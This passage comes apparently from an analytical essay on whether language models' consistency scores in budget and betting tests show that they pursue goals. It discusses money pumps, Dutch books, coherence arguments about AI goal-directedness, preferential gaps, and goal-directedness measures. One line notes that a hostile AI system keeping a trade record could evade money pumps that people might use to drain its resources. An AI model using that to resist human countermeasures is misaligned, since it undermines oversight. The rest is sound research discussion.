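When asked about A alone or B alone, the model gives the first view's answer, because the other two views give different answers. When asked about "A or B", it gives 30 percent, because those two views give the same answer and together have a probability of 0.6. If bets pay 100 dollars, the model will buy a bet on A for 30 dollars and one on B for 40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for 30, so it loses 40 dollars whatever happens.

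Goldstein assumes that the token probabilities have *semantic coherence*, which means that answers to related questions reflect one underlying distribution, as they do in both tables. He also assumes that this distribution is spread over enough rankings or views. He concludes that, if both assumptions hold, the model's preferences must contain a cycle.

That conclusion is too strong for a model at temperature 0. In a random utility model, the fixed utilities can be so close together that the random shocks make every ranking plausible. With three options whose utilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and Gumbel shocks of scale 1, the most likely ranking has a probability of only 19 percent. But a model at temperature 0 always gives the more likely answer, which in every pair is the option with the higher utility, so its choices never form a cycle. Both of Goldstein's assumptions hold in this example.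 *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* is more cautious about its own conditions for stable preferences, which it tests because they don't follow from the architecture. Cycles should be tested for in the same way. The ten Llama models that Song and colleagues tested generally satisfied transitivity.

Goldstein is right that, above temperature 0, any uncertainty about a ranking makes a cycle possible. How much this matters depends on how likely a cycle is. If adjacent options differ by 5 in utility, three sampled answers form a cycle about once in 11,000 tries. But a trader who can repeat an offer without limit can exploit the model without a cycle, by proposing the same bad swap in new conversations until the model accepts.

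Goldstein's assumption about uncertainty also fits some models poorly. He argues that training keeps token probabilities spread out, because varied text rewards intermediate predictions. He mentions but sets aside the further training that chat models get towards answers people prefer, and there is no obvious reason why this would preserve the spread. When Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times at temperature 1, 95 percent of the answers were identical all five times. With the probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 from Goldstein's betting example, that would happen only 1.5 percent of the time. The model was exploitable anyway, because its stable answers to related questions were inconsistent with one another. This suggests that the model lacked semantic coherence, which Goldstein's argument assumes.

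Both of Goldstein's pumps also rely on separate prompts. He accepts that a model that can see its earlier answers could in principle keep its later ones consistent, since after answering 30 and 40 percent it can work out that "A or B" must be 70. He compares such a model to a resolute chooser, who sticks to earlier choices whatever their other preferences are. The forecasting experiment supports him, because the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one prompt.

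Memory and tools extend this protection beyond one conversation. A program could ask the model once for the probabilities of the four ranges, rescale them to sum to 1, and add them to get the probabilities of the other events. No one could make a Dutch book against the resulting 14 probabilities, however the model had arrived at the first four. For preferences, the program could store one ranking and apply it to every offer. Goldstein's argument concerns answers that come straight from token probabilities, so it doesn't apply to answers that a program calculates. The model loses this protection whenever it acts without using the program. Goldstein also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a hostile AI system, but a system that kept a simple record of its trades could avoid them.

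### When scores and losses come apart

A consistent chooser can still make terrible trades. A chooser who always spends everything on good A scores 1, but it would trade 100 units of B for one unit of A. This creates no cycle, because the chooser has gained by its own utility function. But if A and B are assets with equal odds of paying out, the chooser's owner has lost almost all of B's value.

A trader who knows more can also profit from a perfectly rational chooser, for example by selling it an asset that is about to become worthless. The philosopher Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in Dutch book and money pump arguments as someone who knows no more than the agent does. Gustafsson requires this too, because losing to someone better informed needn't show irrationality. Real traders can know more than the agent, and a GARP test can't detect whether it is vulnerable to them.

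Conversely, a low score leads to a loss only if someone can exploit it. Fees alone may be enough to prevent that. In the forecasting experiment, the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B reached 1 percent of the stakes on only 6 of the 100 combinations of stock and date, so a 1 percent fee would have eliminated the profit on the other 94. The same fee would make little difference against Mistral Small 3.2, where the guaranteed profit averaged 20 percent of the stakes. Other obstacles are a cap on the number of offers, a person who approves each purchase, and rival sellers who offer the model better prices.

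A low budget score may also come from a single bad pair of choices, or from a wording that the model will never encounter in use. Even where violations are common, a trader still has to find swaps that the model will accept. Researchers could easily test this by giving a model a stock of goods and letting a trader who has access to its earlier budget choices make a fixed number of offers. They could run the test with and without a record of past trades, and include a second trader who makes offers at random. Comparing the two traders' gains would separate what the model loses through its inconsistency from what it loses by accepting bad offers in general.

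## Whether high scores show that a model pursues goals

Money pumps also support the prediction that capable AI systems will tend to become consistent, because inconsistent choices can lose them money. A fully consistent system acts as if it were maximizing a utility function. On this view, a score like GPT-3.5's 0.998 could be an early sign of a system that pursues goals.

### The case for the inference

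Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2007, when he claimed to show that an agent with no weaknesses others could exploit must maximize expected utility. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Richard Ngo quotes his summary in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Yudkowsky holds that violations of probability theory and decision theory correspond to "qualitatively destructive or dominated behaviors", which leave a system worse off than some alternative would have. He argues that strong and general optimization should remove every violation that is easy enough to find. He therefore expects that people won't be able to predict any particular inconsistency in a highly optimized agent.

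Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim. A goal-directed system, in her sense, consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She argues that because incoherence is wasteful, there is pressure on systems to become more goal-directed, even if logic doesn't require it. The pressure could come from the system itself, from developers who want it to waste less, or from competition between systems. *Agency and Coherence* illustrates competition with a population of replicators that have random reflexes, each of which turns one local situation into another. Some replicators turn A into B, B into C and C back into A. They waste effort returning to where they started, so selection should favour the others.

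The evidence on language models partly fits this. In *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, but larger models showed no clear advantage in the later ladder test.

But even if the prediction is right, it implies only that a system that pursues goals well will look like a utility maximizer. To infer goals from a budget score, we need the converse, that a system that looks like a utility maximizer pursues goals.

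### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, denies the converse. He argues that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function can't be enough. To see why any behaviour qualifies, let $h$ be a complete history of what a system observes and does, and define

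$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the system would take} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system maximizes this function by doing whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that values exactly those twitches.

This construction doesn't work for budget data, because the utility function in Afriat's theorem assigns numbers to bundles, stays the same in every round and rises with quantity. No such function fits the purchases of the chooser who bought (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (45, 10) at prices (2, 1), although a function over histories can give the value 1 to making exactly these purchases in this order. A chooser can therefore fail a budget test, and random choosers almost always fail one with 25 budgets.

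Shah's conclusion still holds for budget scores, because behaviour can pass without being goal-directed. A program that always prints "50 and 50" satisfies GARP, and few people would say it has a goal.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but says it overlooks that a system will also seem goal-directed if it is *useful* to model it as a utility maximizer. The twitching robot's utility function is useless because nobody could write it down without already knowing the twitches. GPT-3.5 does better by this standard, since a function with two fitted parameters summarizes its choices well. But when both parameters are 0.5, the function makes the same predictions as the rule "divide the points in proportion to the returns", which doesn't mention a goal. The usefulness of a utility function is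 evidence of a goal only if the goal predicts something that the simpler description doesn't.

Another defence of the coherence argument appeals to training. A developer who grades a system on outcomes will give low scores to strategies that trade in circles, so training is unlikely to preserve a tendency to make such trades, even though some utility function over histories would justify them. This is a good reason to expect goals in systems trained on outcomes, but it rests on facts about training, and the theorem adds little to it. An evaluator who wanted to know whether a model pursues goals would therefore learn more from how the developer trained it than from its CCEI.

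### Histories, states and bundles

Ngo objects that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to preferences at a single moment over hypothetical options, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about agents' observable behavior over time. Connecting the two requires defining what counts as an outcome.

Ngo considers a traveller who pays 50 dollars for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. If an outcome is defined as a whole history of the world, the traveller is coherent, because they may value round trips. No behaviour could count as incoherent under this definition.

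The trip looks incoherent if an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, but this definition has problems too. No coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, though Ngo accepts that a very capable system would probably preserve its own. Some ordinary goals also can't be judged from a single state. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment may not contain enough information to tell whether they succeeded. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, since they are older and have new memories. We ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but the theorems don't require an agent to ignore them.

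Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real-world behaviour and prefers to talk about goal-directedness, which is more openly subjective. (He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, but that he stood by the broad argument.)

In a budget test, the experimenter settles these questions by assuming that the outcomes are bundles, the order of the rounds is irrelevant and tastes stay fixed. The last two assumptions are only roughly true of people, who get bored or change their minds. They are much closer to true of a language model that answers each budget in a fresh conversation, because it carries no memories from one round to the next. A violation is therefore harder to explain away in such a model than in a person. But the lack of memory also makes a high score less relevant to goals, because the model has no opportunity to work towards anything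 across rounds.

### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley, a co-author of *there are no coherence theorems*, objects to an earlier step. People in AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly show that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links expected utility to the four axioms that Tak and colleagues tested, but it doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

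Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but Thornley thinks they fail for completeness, which requires an agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a holiday and a piano. If they are indifferent, adding 10 dollars to the holiday should make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have a *preferential gap*. A trader might get them to swap the holiday for the piano, and then the piano for the same holiday with 10 dollars less to spend. They can avoid this by never choosing anything strictly worse than an option they already turned down. Under this policy, they keep the piano after giving up the holiday. They never preferred the holiday with less money to the piano, so the policy doesn't require them to act against any strict preference.

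Thornley's critics raise several objections. The policy takes memory, which a system might put to better use. It also assumes that the agent can turn offers down, which isn't always possible, as when a wolf attacks a sheep. Perhaps the best objection is that each choice restricts later ones, so the agent increasingly behaves as if its preferences were complete. Another commenter doubts this, because the agent's behaviour in the money pump doesn't reveal what it would do if offered only the holiday and the piano. Thornley replied that he hadn't yet settled his view of such worries. In response to a related objection, he argues that it matters a lot whether money pumps force agents to complete all their preferences in advance or only gradually, as such choices come up.

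This dispute affects how to read budget data. A chooser might prefer one bundle to another only if it contains more of one good and no less of the other, and have preferential gaps everywhere else. Such a chooser doesn't prefer any bundle on a budget line to another on the same line, so it can pick any of them without acting against a preference. In separate conversations it may behave exactly like Bronars's random chooser and fail GARP almost every time.

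If it can see its earlier choices, however, it can follow Thornley's policy. When it buys (20, 40) at prices (1, 2), it turns down every other bundle it could afford, including (46, 11), which would have cost 68 points. At prices (2, 1), the policy then rules out (45, 10), because that bundle is strictly worse than (46, 11). The policy limits it to 33⅓ units of A, and any smaller quantity satisfies GARP. A chooser with the same preferences can therefore fail the test when it makes the choices in separate conversations and pass when it makes them in one. Passing shows that some complete ranking fits the choices, but the chooser may not have had such a ranking when it started.

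### What animals and language models have in common

Chen and colleagues cite earlier revealed preference studies of children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. An animal can face a budget if, for example, it has a limited number of lever presses and each press delivers a certain amount of food or drink.

A good score shows only that a chooser responds consistently to prices and quantities. A chooser can get one without language, arithmetic or any idea of what money is. This makes the score useful for comparing very different choosers, but it also means that a high score shows little about what goes on inside them.

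We know that a rat has goals because, when hungry, it looks for food even if nobody has offered it a budget, and tries another route when someone blocks the usual one. Its score describes how consistent its preferences are. So the fact that rats and children choose consistently and also pursue goals doesn't show that a high score is evidence of goals. Evidence that a language model has goals would also have to come from behaviour like the rat's search for food.

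### What a budget task leaves out

Budget tasks vary the prices, but they don't test whether a model adjusts to obstacles, which is also part of pursuing a goal, because every purchase succeeds. The model writes two numbers and the round ends. What it buys doesn't affect anything it encounters later, except that its answer may remain in the conversation. An animal eats what it buys, and some of the people in the GPT-3.5 experiment received a bonus based on their decisions, but the model gained or lost nothing.

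The tasks also don't reward planning. A purchase in one round doesn't make later rounds easier, so a chooser who thinks only about the current prices can do as well as one who looks ahead. And 25 consistent answers don't demonstrate persistence, because they may come from applying the same rule 25 times rather than from continuing to work towards one outcome after an interruption.

A modified task could include most of these features. Suppose the instructions give a model ten rounds to collect 300 units of good B and warn that one of the two suppliers will close after the fourth round. A model that pursues the target would stock up early if the remaining supplier were expensive, or switch suppliers if it were not. A model that divides its points in proportion to the returns would carry on as before. Experimenters could also clear the conversation halfway through, leave the model a record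 of its stock and see whether it resumes collecting. The target would still come from the instructions, so success would show that the model can pursue a goal, but not that it has goals of its own.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that starts from a specified outcome. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, MEG, compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that it pursues a utility function $U$ with some degree of competence $\beta$, and the other that it picks at random from $n$ options. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$,

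$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \log P_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n} \right], \qquad P_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}$$

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it always goes towards the cheese, its MEG is $\log 2$, or 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

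MEG can distinguish between rules that have the same CCEI. Suppose two assets are equally likely to pay out, a chooser must put all 100 points on one of them, and the prices are (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally often. Always buying the cheaper asset and always buying A both give a CCEI of 1. If $U$ is the expected payout, the first rule has a MEG of 0.69. The second has a MEG of 0, because A is the better choice only half the time, so the expected payout doesn't help to predict the purchases. These results depend on which outcome the evaluator chooses as $U$. If $U$ is instead the number of units of A, always buying A has the maximum MEG of 0.69.

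The difficulty of the goal also matters. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure, MEG, on agents that had to reach a goal in a small grid while avoiding a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal agent's MEG for that goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. GARP is also fairly easy to satisfy with two goods, since many simple rules do so.

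MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system has zero MEG towards anything it can't affect. If nobody pays out a model's choices, its MEG towards real payouts is therefore 0, however consistent the choices are. Measuring MEG towards the model's own answers has the opposite problem. If the utility functions are flexible enough, every deterministic system has the maximum MEG towards its own actions, for the same reason that any behaviour maximizes some utility function over histories. They therefore see little insight in applying the measure to a language model's own text. The measure is better suited to a model acting in an environment where evaluators can measure the results and run other policies for comparison, though the calculation may be intractable in large environments.

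### Goals in medical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing language models for goals, because its tasks involve uncertain consequences. In cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying, models had to diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, they gave the probability that the patient had the condition. Yamin and colleagues then estimated which weights on avoiding false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals best explained the decisions.

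For example, suppose these costs are 1, 4 and 0.5, and the model puts the probability of illness at $p$. The expected cost is $1 - p$ for diagnosing the illness, $4p$ for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The model should diagnose the illness when $p$ is above 0.5, rule it out when $p$ is below 0.125 and defer in between. The table shows the percentage of decisions that match such a rule. The first column of figures uses the costs each model said it would apply in general, and the other two use costs fitted to its decisions.

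| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities predict their decisions poorly. The fitted costs do better, partly because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions that the table counts. The percentages can also overstate how much the fitted costs explain. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a deferral cost near zero explains that perfectly. A model that deferred every time without reading the case would match its fitted costs in 100 percent of decisions, much as an even splitter scores 1 on a budget test. Comparing each percentage with the share of the model's most common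 decision would show how much better the fitted costs do than a guess that the model always makes that decision.

Yamin and colleagues ran a more informative test by telling the models in the prompt which costs to use. The costs fitted to the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction but often undershot or overshot the target. They moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek-R1. If the models had adopted the stated costs and kept their beliefs, the predicted improvement in each setting should have closely matched the actual one, but the correlation between the two was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 with costs re-estimated after the prompt, but those estimates come from the same decisions whose effect they are used to predict.

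Giving the models the true probability of illness should have changed only their beliefs, but it also raised the fitted cost of deferring relative to that of a wrong diagnosis. The improvements predicted from better beliefs alone had a slightly negative correlation with the actual ones (−0.26). Learning how likely an illness is gives a doctor no reason to change a settled view of how bad it is to miss it. So even where one set of costs fits a model's decisions well, those costs depend partly on the prompt. This result is much stronger evidence about goals than a consistency score from one prompt, because a stable goal should stay the same when the prompt changes in this way. It applies to these four models, none of which dates from 2026.

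### Goals behind a low score

People have goals but don't always score well. The Dutch adults in the study by Choi and colleagues averaged 0.881, and nobody would conclude that the lower-scoring half had no goals. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggests, as low-confidence speculation, that people and animals have values that influence their decisions in some contexts and not in others, rather than one fixed utility function that they maximize. Such a chooser could pursue a goal tenaciously in one context and still violate GARP when an analyst pools choices from several.

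A test can also miss a goal because it leaves out something the goal depends on. Suppose a shop's ordering program keeps 50 units each of goods A and B in stock. On Monday only B has sold out, so at prices (1, 2) the program spends its 100 points on (0, 50). On Tuesday only A has sold out, so at prices (2, 1) it buys (50, 0). Each bundle would have cost only 50 points on the other day, so the CCEI is 0.50, well below the average for random choosers on GPT-3.5's budgets. Yet the program reliably restores the same stock levels after customers deplete them, which is closer to pursuing a goal than anything GPT-3.5 had to do to score 0.998.

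MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that their own measure can be misleadingly low if evaluators leave out the variable that a system's goal concerns. In the shop, recording the stock before each order would be enough to reveal the goal, but with a language model, evaluators may not know which variable to record.
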